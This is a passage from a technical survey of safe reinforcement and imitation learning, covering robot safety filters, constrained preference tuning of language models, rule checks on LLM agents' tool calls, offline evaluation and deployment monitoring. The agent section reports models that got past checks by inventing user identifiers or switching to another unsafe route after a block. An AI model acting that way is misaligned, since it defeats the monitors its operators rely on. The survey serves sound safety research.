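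Moving obstacles require the robot to replan quickly, so the extra computation matters more. *D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) combines barrier guidance with a controller that refines the trajectory at every denoising step. The paper reports better safety and faster planning than earlier methods in three simulated settings with moving obstacles and one with a static obstacle.

### Building the projection into training

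In principle, a designer can also project the policy itself, by moving the neural network's parameters to the nearest values that make all its actions safe. But the set of safe parameters is usually too irregular to compute.

*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) pairs a neural network policy with a much simpler one. Its method, REVEL, divides the state space into regions and gives the simple policy one linear rule for each. Verification software can then calculate every state that the simple policy might reach under a worst-case model of the environment, and prove that none of them is unsafe. The system takes the network's action if the next state would stay within this set of states proven safe under the worst-case model. Otherwise, it takes the simple policy's action.

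REVEL repeatedly copies the simple policy into a network, improves the network by reinforcement learning, and projects the result back onto the set of provably safe simple policies. The projection is a form of imitation learning. Each update moves the simple policy's linear rules closer to the network's behaviour, then moves their parameters back into a range where the software has proved every policy safe.

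The same projection could turn a finished clone into a provably safe policy, but REVEL requires explicit worst-case equations of motion and a safe policy to start from. It also collects the data for its imitation step with DAgger, which requires running the policy. A few linear rules might approximate a clone that uses positions and speeds, but probably not one that uses camera images.

Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, project a neural network's actions during training, and the finished policy runs without a filter. Several safety steps follow each ordinary imitation step. Each safety step runs the network on the training states, projects its actions onto the safe set, and trains the network to output the projected actions.

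They tested this on a simulated racing car:

| Training method | Episodes with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Cloning an expert that drove with a filter | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Cloning with a safety penalty, best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Interleaved safety steps | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

Recording demonstrations with the filter active cut violations by more than half, but the cloned policy still made errors that the filter had prevented during recording. Interleaving did much better, with almost no loss of speed.

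However, all the methods collected new data with DAgger as they trained, so the test wasn't offline, and the improvement came largely from that new data. When Cao and Borrelli trained plain clones from scratch, the clones had violations in 3.6% of episodes if the data came from an interleaved run and 30.6% if it came from a plain run. The safety steps had changed where the car drove during training, which changed what the expert demonstrated.

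In a simpler experiment with a fixed set of 2,000 states and no new data, the network had to plan movements for an object with limits on its position, speed and acceleration. Interleaving reduced the share of episodes with violations from 58% to between 0 and 1%. The unconstrained plan broke a limit in about 70% of the training states. In a variant where only 1.5% of states needed a correction, additional safety steps stopped helping because they mostly affected states that were already safe. A policy cloned from a careful demonstrator is likely to be closer to this variant.

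The proof also covers only the training states, so Cao and Borrelli still recommend a run-time filter as a fallback. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) extends training to states that are missing from the data. It generates artificial states in which robots head towards obstacles, walls or each other, and trains the policy to imitate the filter's corrected action in each one. Although the method is part of an online algorithm, this step requires no interaction with the environment, so a designer could add it to behaviour cloning. The designer would have to supply the policy's observation for each artificial state, which is easy for positions and speeds but difficult for camera images.

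## Constraining language models tuned on fixed data

A chatbot that answers a single question is much like the warehouse robot at its crossing. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the episode then ends. The model can't drift off course over hundreds of steps as a robot can. But it will write answers that nobody has judged, so constraining it still requires estimating how unsafe those answers are.

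The simplest approach is to filter the demonstrations. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers is behaviour cloning, so engineers can delete the harmful examples and clone the rest, as BC-Safe does with trajectories. Luck matters less here than in the warehouse, because whether an answer is harmful depends mostly on its text. But the trained model copies unhelpful refusals as closely as good answers. Most research therefore uses preference pairs, in which people compare two answers to the same prompt.

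### Safe RLHF, an online forerunner

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) fits a reward model to such comparisons, then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a cost model and a Lagrange multiplier. Crowdworkers compared answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each answer safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. The cost model learned to give unsafe answers positive scores and safe answers negative ones.

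Dai and colleagues originally wanted to limit the cost of every answer, but that is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. During training, the model kept generating new answers, the cost model scored them, and the algorithm adjusted λ. Between rounds, people labelled new answers. From the second round, the researchers also added prompts that had provoked harmful answers. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on their evaluation prompts had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%.

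A team with a fixed dataset can't collect those new labels. It can still see what the tuned model would do, because generating text in a laboratory is harmless and takes few resources, but it has no reliable way to judge the new answers.

### Finding the multiplier before training

The offline version adds a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the model as it was before preference tuning:

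$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le d$$

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. The KL term is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the tuned model's answers. It measures how far the tuned model has moved from the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

For any multiplier λ, define a new policy by reweighting the reference model's answers:

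$$p_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z_\lambda(x)}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Z_λ(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms shows that r − λc equals β log(p_λ/π_ref) + β log Z_λ. Substituting this into the Lagrangian gives

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z_\lambda(x)]+\lambda d-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_\lambda)$$

Only the last term depends on π. It is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy for a given multiplier is p_λ.

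The remaining terms depend only on λ. They are convex, and their slope is the budget minus the expected cost of p_λ. Their minimum is therefore at the multiplier where the expected cost equals the budget, or at zero if the unconstrained policy is already within budget. Z_λ(x) is an average over the reference model's answers, so an engineer can sample those answers once, score them and solve for λ before training anything.

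Suppose the reference model has three possible answers to a prompt. The harmful one has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, the safe one has a reward of 1, and a refusal has a reward of 0. With β = 1 and a limit of 10% harmful answers, the calculation gives a multiplier of about 3.49:

| Answer | Reference | Tuned without a constraint | Tuned with λ = 3.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 50% | 78% | 10% |
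| Safe and helpful | 30% | 17% | 72% |
| Refusal | 20% | 4% | 18% |

A multiplier of 3 would leave 15% of answers harmful, and a multiplier of 4 would leave 6%. The penalty for leaving the reference makes the policy change gradually with the multiplier, whereas in the warehouse it switched abruptly at the critical multiplier. A single model can therefore meet the limit exactly, without a mixture.

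The engineer still has to train a network to produce these probabilities. Calculating Z_λ exactly would mean adding up every possible answer, but it has the same value for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the network compares two of them. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) relies on this and minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

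where y₊ is the preferred answer, y₋ is the other one and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). To build in the constraint, the engineer relabels each pair at random, using σ of the difference in r − λc as the probability that an answer wins. In the example, the harmful answer would beat the safe one in 73% of comparisons without the constraint and in 8% with it.

### Results with fixed preference data

In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this two-stage procedure on a model with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 128 reference answers to each of 1,000 prompts and used these to predict how much safer the tuned model would be at eight multipliers. They then trained all eight models. Six predictions fell within the 95% confidence interval of the measured result, and the other two models were slightly safer than predicted. Each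 model took about 15 hours to train on one graphics processor.

The same cost model set the multiplier and scored the results, so the close match shows that training hit its target but not that the target reflected human judgement. The calculated multiplier also tended to be too high when the safety requirement was strict and fewer than about 100 answers were sampled per prompt.

Huang and colleagues also offer a version for teams without reward and cost models. It tunes one model for helpfulness and another for safety, then uses the changes in their probabilities as scores. It did slightly worse, partly because those scores predicted human preferences less accurately.

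Constrained DPO (C-DPO), from Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, uses the same formula but searches for λ by trial. It tunes a model at one multiplier, measures the cost of the model's answers with a cost model, adjusts λ and tunes again. Liu and colleagues set the limit at an average cost of zero:

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
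|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| Plain DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

Plain DPO made the model more harmful, as unconstrained tuning does in the three-answer example. C-DPO met the limit and got a much higher reward than Safe RLHF. However, the Safe RLHF model was tuned from a different base model, which may explain part of the gap.

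Dai and colleagues found that none of seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100 worked as well as their adaptive multiplier. The closed form implies that the right fixed penalty should work just as well, so the seven they tried may have been too far apart.

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) presents SACPO, which tunes a model first for helpfulness and then for safety. The second step uses the helpful model as its reference and β/λ as the penalty strength. This works in theory because exp((r − λc)/β) is the product of exp(r/β) and exp(−λc/β). In the example, the first step gives the unconstrained column of the table. The second multiplies the harmful answer's 78% by e^−3.49, or about 0.03, and rescales the probabilities, which gives the constrained column. The two steps can use data from different prompts, so a team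 can apply only the safety step to a model that is already helpful.

GPT-4 compared the answers of several tuned models with those of the starting model. The table shows how often the tuned model won:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO for helpfulness only | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| SACPO, β/λ = 0.1 | 73.1% | 57.2% |
| SACPO, β/λ = 0.025 | 68.5% | 80.5% |
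| SACPO, β/λ = 0.01 | 62.7% | 79.3% |

The best SACPO setting beat Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the harmlessness test used only 83 prompts, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points. A win rate also doesn't measure how often a model causes harm, so the test can't show whether the model met any budget. Wachi and colleagues chose among several values of β/λ instead of calculating one. In theory the order of the steps doesn't matter, but when they tuned for safety first, one setting won only 42.8% of the helpfulness comparisons.

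*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) aims to remove harmful answers altogether, which corresponds to an unlimited multiplier. In the example, that would give 80% safe answers and 20% refusals. SafeDPO needs only a safe-or-unsafe label for each logged answer. According to *BSO* (2026), SafeDPO flips every pair in which people preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, then runs DPO with an extra margin between safe and unsafe answers. *BSO* calls this margin a heuristic, whereas Kim and colleagues report that it leaves the theoretical optimum unchanged.

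The conference poster by Kim and colleagues reports close to 100% safe answers, but a more conservative model. A third-party summary of *SafeDPO* reports a harmlessness rate of 96.87% on a standard dataset and training 25 times faster than with Safe RLHF. The method has worked on models with up to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The main tests of the other methods used models of about 7 billion.

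Researchers have also improved methods that adjust λ during training. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the risk that the final policy exceeds the budget, as in the warehouse cycle. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) instead solves for λ using a closed form. It proves that the statistical part of the error, as in Ko and colleagues' bound, shrinks with the square root of the amount of data and is larger where coverage is poor.

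### Harm that the constraint misses

A limit on the average rate of harmful answers can do little to reduce harm on the most dangerous prompts. Suppose one prompt in ten is like the example and the rest can't lead to harm. A model tuned without the constraint then gives harmful answers to 78% of the dangerous prompts but only 7.8% of all prompts. That is within the 10% limit, so the multiplier is zero and the constraint has no effect.

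Averaging scores is also a problem because very safe answers can offset harmful ones. The C-DPO model with λ = 0.4 met its limit with an average cost of −0.58, but individual costs varied widely. If they followed a bell curve, nearly half of its answers would have had a positive cost, which marks an answer as unsafe. In *Cat-DPO*, Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) observe that models tuned with a single safety score can look safe on average while remaining relatively unsafe in a few categories of harm. Their method gives each category its own margin. This should help when the categories match the real risks, but harm can still be concentrated in a few prompts within a category.

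Errors in the cost model do more damage after tuning than before. Suppose the cost model in the three-answer example scores one in ten harmful answers as safe. These missed answers make up 5% of the reference model's answers. Tuning makes them more common because they have a high reward and no apparent cost. When the estimated harm rate reaches 10%, they make up 24% of all answers, and the true harm rate is 34%. Raising the multiplier further can't bring the true rate below 27%.

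A cost model can realistically misclassify one answer in ten. Dai and colleagues' first cost model classified 95.62% of test answers correctly, but the models for the next two rounds, which included prompts designed to provoke harm, were right on only about 85%. Wachi and colleagues' bound on the constraint violation grows exponentially with the error in the scores divided by β. At β = 0.1, a combined error of 0.5 makes the exponential factor about 22,000, so the bound is too loose to be useful. Huang and colleagues prove that the violation grows only in proportion to the cost model's error, but they don't specify the constant.

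The comparisons alone can't support an absolute limit either. Adding the same amount to the cost of every answer to a prompt changes no comparison, so the data can show which of two answers is safer but not whether either is safe. Safe RLHF solves this with separate labels for whether each answer is safe. Huang and colleagues instead require the tuned model to be safer than the reference model by a set margin, but the tuned model may still be unsafe if the reference is very harmful.

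The formula also reweights only answers the reference model can already give. If the reference model refuses a dangerous request once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise complies, a large enough multiplier could in principle make refusal the usual response. But a set of 128 samples would contain no refusals 88% of the time, leaving the engineer no safe answer to promote. The model therefore has to be trained on demonstrations of safe answers first.

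For the same reason, no finite multiplier reduces the probability of a harmful answer to zero. At a 10% rate, someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites Lee and colleagues, who studied how DPO reduces harmful outputs inside the network and found that it suppresses harmful behaviour without removing it. This helps explain why users can still provoke such behaviour with carefully written prompts.

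### Checking an agent's tool calls

Safe RLHF covers single exchanges. A language-model *agent*, such as one that books flights or edits files, takes many actions, and each *tool call* can change something outside the model. Developers can check these calls before they run, as they can with a robot's actions, regardless of how the model was trained.

*AgentSpec* (2025) introduced a small language for such rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a payment could trigger a rule that checks whether the amount exceeds a threshold and, if so, asks the user to confirm. The researchers wrote rules for agents that run code, control robots and drive vehicles. *ShieldAgent* (2025) converts written safety policies into sets of linked rules. For each action, it plans a series of checks to determine which of the rules' conditions are true. A mistake in a check could still let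 a forbidden action through.

Newer systems check more than the current call. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, have the agent submit a structured plan before it uses any tool. Their monitor checks:

- whether the agent has permission for each step
- whether a step is irreversible or reaches sensitive data
- whether it sends information over the network
- whether its arguments contain passwords or suspicious addresses
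- whether the plan stays within its spending budget

The monitor also adds up permissions, costs and repeated unsafe attempts across the session. This can catch an agent that splits one large payment into several small ones.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, which lets developers write rules about the order of an agent's tool calls. A rule could require the agent to verify a customer's identity before opening an account record. Rules can also refer to the data a tool reads or changes. Agent-C can detect a violation while the model is still writing the call.

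Blocking a call prevents that violation but doesn't give the agent a better plan. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) found that checks intercepted forbidden actions in up to 94% of episodes, but the agents often failed to find an acceptable alternative before they ran out of turns. The robot stuck behind a pillar had the same problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes models that got around checks by inventing user identifiers to pass authentication, or by switching to a different unsafe route after a block. A rule that only checks whether an identifier is present would accept an invented one.

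False alarms are common too. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study that replayed recorded agent runs and found that generic rules raised alarms on 29.3% of the harmless ones. Stopping the agent at every alarm would interrupt those runs.

Blocking forbidden calls can also improve task completion. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) studied cases in which a forbidden call would have silently corrupted a database and made the task impossible to finish. Blocking the call kept the task achievable, so the agents completed more tasks and broke fewer rules.

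The strongest reported result comes from combining checks with planning. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes SOTERIA, a system in which the agent writes a structured plan and software verifies it against the rules before any tool runs. If a call is later blocked, the agent uses the verified plan to work out how to continue. Across several benchmarks, SOTERIA completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as the best alternatives and broke no rules. These results cover only the rules that the developers wrote down.

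### Why rules give weaker guarantees than shields

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* concludes that run-time monitors such as AgentSpec and Agent-C offer the best combination of practicality and demonstrated safety, but guarantee safety for only one or a few steps. Unlike a shield, a rule about a tool call usually has no model of the call's consequences, so it can account for later steps only if its author foresaw that particular sequence.

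Suppose an airline lets its agent cancel bookings on request but forbids it from selling seats on full flights. A customer asks to move to an earlier flight. The agent cancels the existing booking and then finds that both flights are full. It has broken no rule, but it can no longer get the customer home that day. A developer who anticipated this could require the agent to reserve the new seat before cancelling the old one. Without that rule, the monitor would need a model of what a cancellation does and which actions remain available afterwards.

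For a booking system, developers could write such a model, because they know how each call changes the records. They could then search backwards from the unacceptable states, as with the robot driving towards a shelf. An email is harder to model, because its consequences depend on what the recipient does next. In practice, developers can instead mark such calls as irreversible and ask a person to approve them, which limits how much the agent can do on its own.

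## Testing the constraint before and during deployment

An operator still has to test whether a finished policy, with or without a filter, stays within the safety limit. Evidence from the log is the easiest to get, because the operator doesn't have to run the system. Supervised trials are more convincing, but they take time and carry some risk. Trial results apply only to conditions like those of the trial, so the operator also has to monitor the system in use.

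### Estimating cost from the log

*Importance sampling* estimates a new policy's cost by reweighting the logged episodes. An episode counts for more if the new policy would produce it more often than the behaviour policy did. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the weight of an episode of H steps as

$$w=\frac{\pi(a_1\mid s_1)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a_1\mid s_1)}\times\cdots\times\frac{\pi(a_H\mid s_H)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a_H\mid s_H)}$$

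where π is the new policy and π_log is the behaviour policy. The estimate is the average of each episode's weight times its cost. It is correct on average if the behaviour policy had some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take. It needs no critic and no model of the environment, but it does need the behaviour policy's probabilities, which an engineer has to estimate if people produced the log.

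The method works well in the warehouse, where an episode is one decision. For the policy that crosses fast a quarter of the time, each logged fast crossing has a weight of 0.32 and each slow crossing a weight of 3.79. The 21 collisions have a total weight of 10.1, which gives an estimated collision rate of 2% over the 505 crossings. More than a third of that weight comes from the single slow collision.

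The method fails on long episodes because it multiplies the ratios from every step. Suppose the operators chose between two actions at random at each of 50 steps, and the new policy chooses the first action with probability 0.9. An episode that contains only the first action then has a weight of 1.8 to the 50th power, or about 6 trillion. The new policy would typically take the first action about 45 times, but only one logged episode in 475 million would contain it at least that many times.

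The estimate is usually too low. In a log of 10,000 such episodes, the weights would probably average less than 0.01, although their true average is 1. If every episode had the same cost, the estimate would then be less than a hundredth of the true cost.

The usual error bars don't reveal the problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example in which the variance of the weights rises from 2.8 at 4 steps to 5.8 billion at 64. An estimate of that variance from 100,000 simulated episodes was lower at 64 steps than at 32, because the episodes with the largest weights were too rare to appear. In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026), the values often exceeded the largest number the computer could store.

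A better warning sign is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted episodes that would be about as informative as the weighted ones. It equals the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 10,000 episodes in the example, it would be a handful. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends reporting it alongside several estimators, their uncertainty and simple clinical baselines.

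Dividing by the total weight gives *weighted importance sampling*. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), this adds some bias but can greatly reduce the variance. But in the 50-step example, the estimate would mostly be the average cost of that handful of episodes.

Evaluation methods that use the recorded states can need less data than importance sampling, which treats every sequence of actions as a separate case. Jiang and Xie describe a system with one state and two actions, where a moderately large log should be enough to evaluate any policy, but importance sampling needs exponentially more data as episodes get longer. Fitted Q evaluation and methods that weight individual state-action pairs avoid this growth, but they need an accurate critic or accurate weights, and the recorded state must include everything that affects what happens next.

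Preparing the data badly can also invalidate these estimates. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, tested insulin-dosing policies on 30 simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. Researchers often group irregular medical records into fixed intervals before training. If a nurse raises the insulin dose after a glucose spike in the same interval, the grouped record can make the spike appear to follow the dose. In real intensive-care records, grouping reversed the order in more than 70% of such cases.

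Fitted Q evaluation was reasonably accurate for policies trained on the unprocessed simulated data. On grouped data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times the baseline for policies that matched the baseline or did worse. The evaluation used the same distorted records as the training, so it repeated the error. Frost and colleagues also reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare and found that 45 used only historical data for evaluation. Only three included a prospective trial in people.

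### Safety tests that can reject every policy

A single estimate doesn't show how wrong it might be, so an operator needs an upper bound on cost that holds with a stated confidence. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) contrasts exact bounds, which can require a lot of data, with approximate ones from *bootstrapping*, which resamples the log many times and measures how much the estimate varies. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests using confidence intervals to decide whether to deploy a policy. A wide interval means that the data can't support the decision. *PERRY* (2025) computes intervals from a mixture of real and synthetic data.

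Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built this decision into the learning algorithm. They call an algorithm *Seldonian* if the probability that it returns a policy violating the user's constraint is at most δ. The usual design has three steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose one candidate policy that is likely to perform well and pass the test.
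3. Use the second part to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's violations. Return the policy if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The second part must be data the algorithm hasn't used, because a policy that looked safe only by luck, like one of the five equally risky routes, would look safe again if tested on the same data.

Suppose the warehouse engineer holds back half the log, including 50 slow crossings without a collision. The 95% upper bound on the collision rate for "always slow" is 5.8%, so the policy fails the 2% limit. It would fail even if it only had to be no worse than the current operators, who collide in 4.2% of crossings. The algorithm would return no solution, although slow crossings may well be safe enough.

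Thomas and colleagues demonstrated the approach on a calculator that recommends insulin doses before meals, using a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The calculator had two adjustable settings, and the constraint was that a new policy must not increase low blood sugar. Once each simulated day, the system drew settings at random from a range that a physician might choose. Each day was one episode with a single draw, so importance sampling needed only one ratio per episode and didn't have to multiply ratios across decisions.

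The algorithm compared 27 narrower ranges of settings. Because there were so few, it tested them all on the full dataset instead of holding data back, and made each test stricter to account for the number of tests. It allowed a 5% chance of error. Thomas and colleagues call it "quasi-Seldonian" because it relied on a statistical approximation.

In 200 trials, the safety-constrained algorithm never chose a range that made low blood sugar more common. It sometimes found an improvement with a month of data and always did with about five months. A standard algorithm that chose the range with the best estimated performance often made low blood sugar more common when it had little data. It needed roughly 75 days of data to avoid this in 95% of trials.

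The constraint covered only low blood sugar. Time spent with high blood sugar increased, because lower insulin doses reduce low blood sugar but worsen high blood sugar. When Thomas and colleagues instead prohibited any increase in high blood sugar, none of the 27 ranges could both satisfy the constraint and improve overall performance. The algorithm returned no solution in any of the 32 trials.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applied a Seldonian test to language models. Engineers can generate new answers to held-back prompts, so the test doesn't need importance sampling. The method trained the model online under a pessimistic cost limit, then tested it. With a permitted error rate of 10%, it returned no unsafe model in 30 trials.

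That result is weaker than it looks because thirty successes rule out only failure rates above 9.5%. Every candidate also passed, so the experiment didn't show whether the test can reject a bad model. The cost model learned only from comparisons between answers, which can't support an absolute limit. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee assumes users will send the same kinds of prompts as in training.

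### Counting violations in supervised trials

Trials measure the new policy directly, so they avoid the problems of reweighting a log. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$$p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Runs, all without a violation | Violation rates ruled out |
|---|---|
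| 20 | above 13.9% |
| 30 | above 9.5% |
| 60 | above 4.9% |
| 149 | above 2.0% |
| 299 | above 1.0% |
| 2,995 | above 0.1% |

Published bounds can differ because they follow different conventions. *Physical AI* (2026) uses a two-sided interval, which reserves half of the permitted error for the upper bound. After 20 successes in 20 trials, it gives a lower bound of 83.2% on the success rate, which rules out only failure rates above 16.8%.

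Many robot studies include too few runs to show that a policy meets a strict limit on violations. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) notes that researchers commonly use fewer than 50. Even 50 runs without a violation would show only, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below about 5.8%.

A small test also rejects most good policies. A robot with a true collision rate of 1% has only a 22% chance of completing 149 crossings without a collision. To give it an 80% chance of passing a test against the 2% limit, the operator would need to run about 1,000 crossings and allow around a dozen collisions. Such a test makes sense only with soft obstacles or in a simulator.

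The operator has to set the number of runs and the pass mark in advance. An engineer who tests ten versions of a policy, each with a true rate of 2%, has about a 40% chance that at least one will pass the 149-run test. Sequential tests account for repeated checks, so they allow early stopping without raising the chance of a false pass. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test that needed up to 32% fewer trials to compare imitation-learning policies.

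The formula also assumes that runs are independent and resemble real use. Runs that share an operator, a setup or a session may all succeed or fail for the same reason. If the warehouse team runs all 149 crossings on one quiet afternoon, the result shows little about how the policy behaves during the morning rush.

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) describes a careful comparison of two cloned policies. The evaluator didn't know which policy was running, and each policy ran twice from each of ten matched starting positions. However, the success criterion ignored collisions with other items. A safety trial needs a separate count of violations, and recording the closest distance to an obstacle on each run would also reveal near misses.

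### When a proof makes counting less important

A filter built from a known model may come with a proof that no violation can occur while certain assumptions hold. Testing those assumptions is then a better use of time than counting runs without a violation, since 149 such runs would still leave a 2% violation rate possible.

For a filter based on stopping distance, the engineer has to check the braking strength, the sensing error, the reaction delay and the top speed of anything that might cross the robot's path. Each braking test gives a measured distance instead of a yes or no, so a few dozen tests can show how much margin remains. In the earlier example, the filter allowed 1.41 m/s at 1 metre from an obstacle, based on braking of 1 m/s². If a heavy load reduces braking to 0.8 m/s², the robot needs 1.25 metres to stop and hits the obstacle, so the tests should use the heaviest load and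 the most slippery floor.

Ordinary trials may barely test the filter. If a cloned policy needs correction at one crossing in 50, a trial of 149 crossings would test the filter about three times. Because the filter is supposed to work with any policy, the engineer can test it more often by attaching it to one built to drive at soft obstacles.

The proof for the interval shield that Galesloot and colleagues computed from a log may not hold if the list of possible outcomes for each action is incomplete or the logged transition rates no longer apply. The engineer should check both, and should count how often the shield uses its fallback rule. Most neural-network filters have no proof that covers the whole system, so counting violations remains the main test for them.

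### Monitoring the filter and the policy

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* recommends *silent deployment* before anyone acts on a system's advice. The system receives live data and records what it would recommend. This can expose missing inputs and strange recommendations without affecting patients, but it can't show what would happen if doctors followed the advice.

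During deployment, the operator can track how often the filter intervenes. Interventions are usually much more common than violations, so a change in their rate shows up sooner. Suppose the filter intervened at 3% of crossings during trials. In 200 crossings, the operator would expect about six interventions, and 16 would be strong evidence that something had changed. A sudden fall in interventions also needs investigating, because a blocked sensor can stop the filter from detecting obstacles.

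The operator should also compare task success with the filter on and off, using a simulator or soft obstacles for the unfiltered runs. Everything else must stay the same, including steps such as the translation into joint movements, which accounted for most of the lost success with PACS. Detecting small differences requires many runs. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, under common statistical settings.

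An average can hide failures to recover, so the operator should also record whether the robot finishes its task after each intervention, how long it takes and how soon the safety filter intervenes again. Several interventions in quick succession may mean that the policy keeps proposing the same blocked action. Runs with interventions are often harder from the start, so the operator should compare them with unfiltered runs from the same starting positions.

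Conditions can also drift from those in the log. The warehouse might add faster vehicles, move its shelves or give the robot heavier loads. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* notes that patients, workflows, capacity and clinical standards can change, and that users may learn to anticipate the system. Comparing current states and actions with the log can reveal such changes before they cause violations.

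### Setting alarm thresholds

Many monitors score how unusual or risky each situation looks. *Conformal calibration* sets the score that triggers an alarm. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a version that uses the highest score from each of a set of successful runs.

With 99 successful runs, the engineer can sort these maximum scores and set the threshold at the fifth highest. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its maximum is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. If the original log contains only human demonstrations, the engineer can't use it for calibration and has to collect new runs with the policy and its filter running, for example during supervised trials.

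Other monitors, such as the one in *SAFE* (2025), use a threshold that changes during a run. This allows for tasks in which some stages normally produce higher scores than others.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) calibrates its alarm this way, using only successful runs. A score unrelated to danger could meet the same 5% limit and miss nearly every failure. Measuring missed failures requires examples of failure. A 5% false-alarm rate may also be too high, since a warehouse with 1,000 successful crossings a day would have 50 false alarms daily.

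*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) uses a vision-language model to dismiss harmless anomalies, such as an irrelevant change in the scene. This could save staff time, but if the model dismisses a correct alarm, the failure is missed.

Conformal calibration also assumes that the data is *exchangeable*, meaning that the calibration runs and the new run would be equally likely to occur in any order. Drift breaks this assumption. If the engineer calibrates an alarm in an empty warehouse, the alarm may go off falsely far more often than 5% of the time in the busy season. The extra alarms are useful evidence of change, but the engineer has to recalibrate. Some implementations are approximate even without drift. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out a correction for small samples and so describes its error level as approximate.

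### An insulin policy tested in hospital

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained a dosing policy from hospital records and then tested it in patients. They used records of 12,981 inpatients to train a model that predicts how a patient's blood sugar will change, and trained the policy on that model's predictions. As a safeguard, they also trained the policy to reproduce clinicians' doses so that its recommendations would stay within a reasonable range.

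Wang and colleagues tested the policy in stages before starting a clinical trial. They first evaluated it on logged data, using weighted importance sampling among other measures. They then compared its recommendations for 40 patients with an expert panel's. The policy differed from the panel by an average of 1.18 units of insulin, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones. Next, they tested its recommendations using data from another hospital. Finally, they installed the system on a hospital's computers and evaluated it there.

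The trial's 16 patients saw their average blood sugar fall from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and none had severe low blood sugar. The fall is encouraging, but the trial had no comparison group, so ordinary hospital care may explain part of it. With so few patients, the true risk of a severe episode could still be as high as about 17% per patient.

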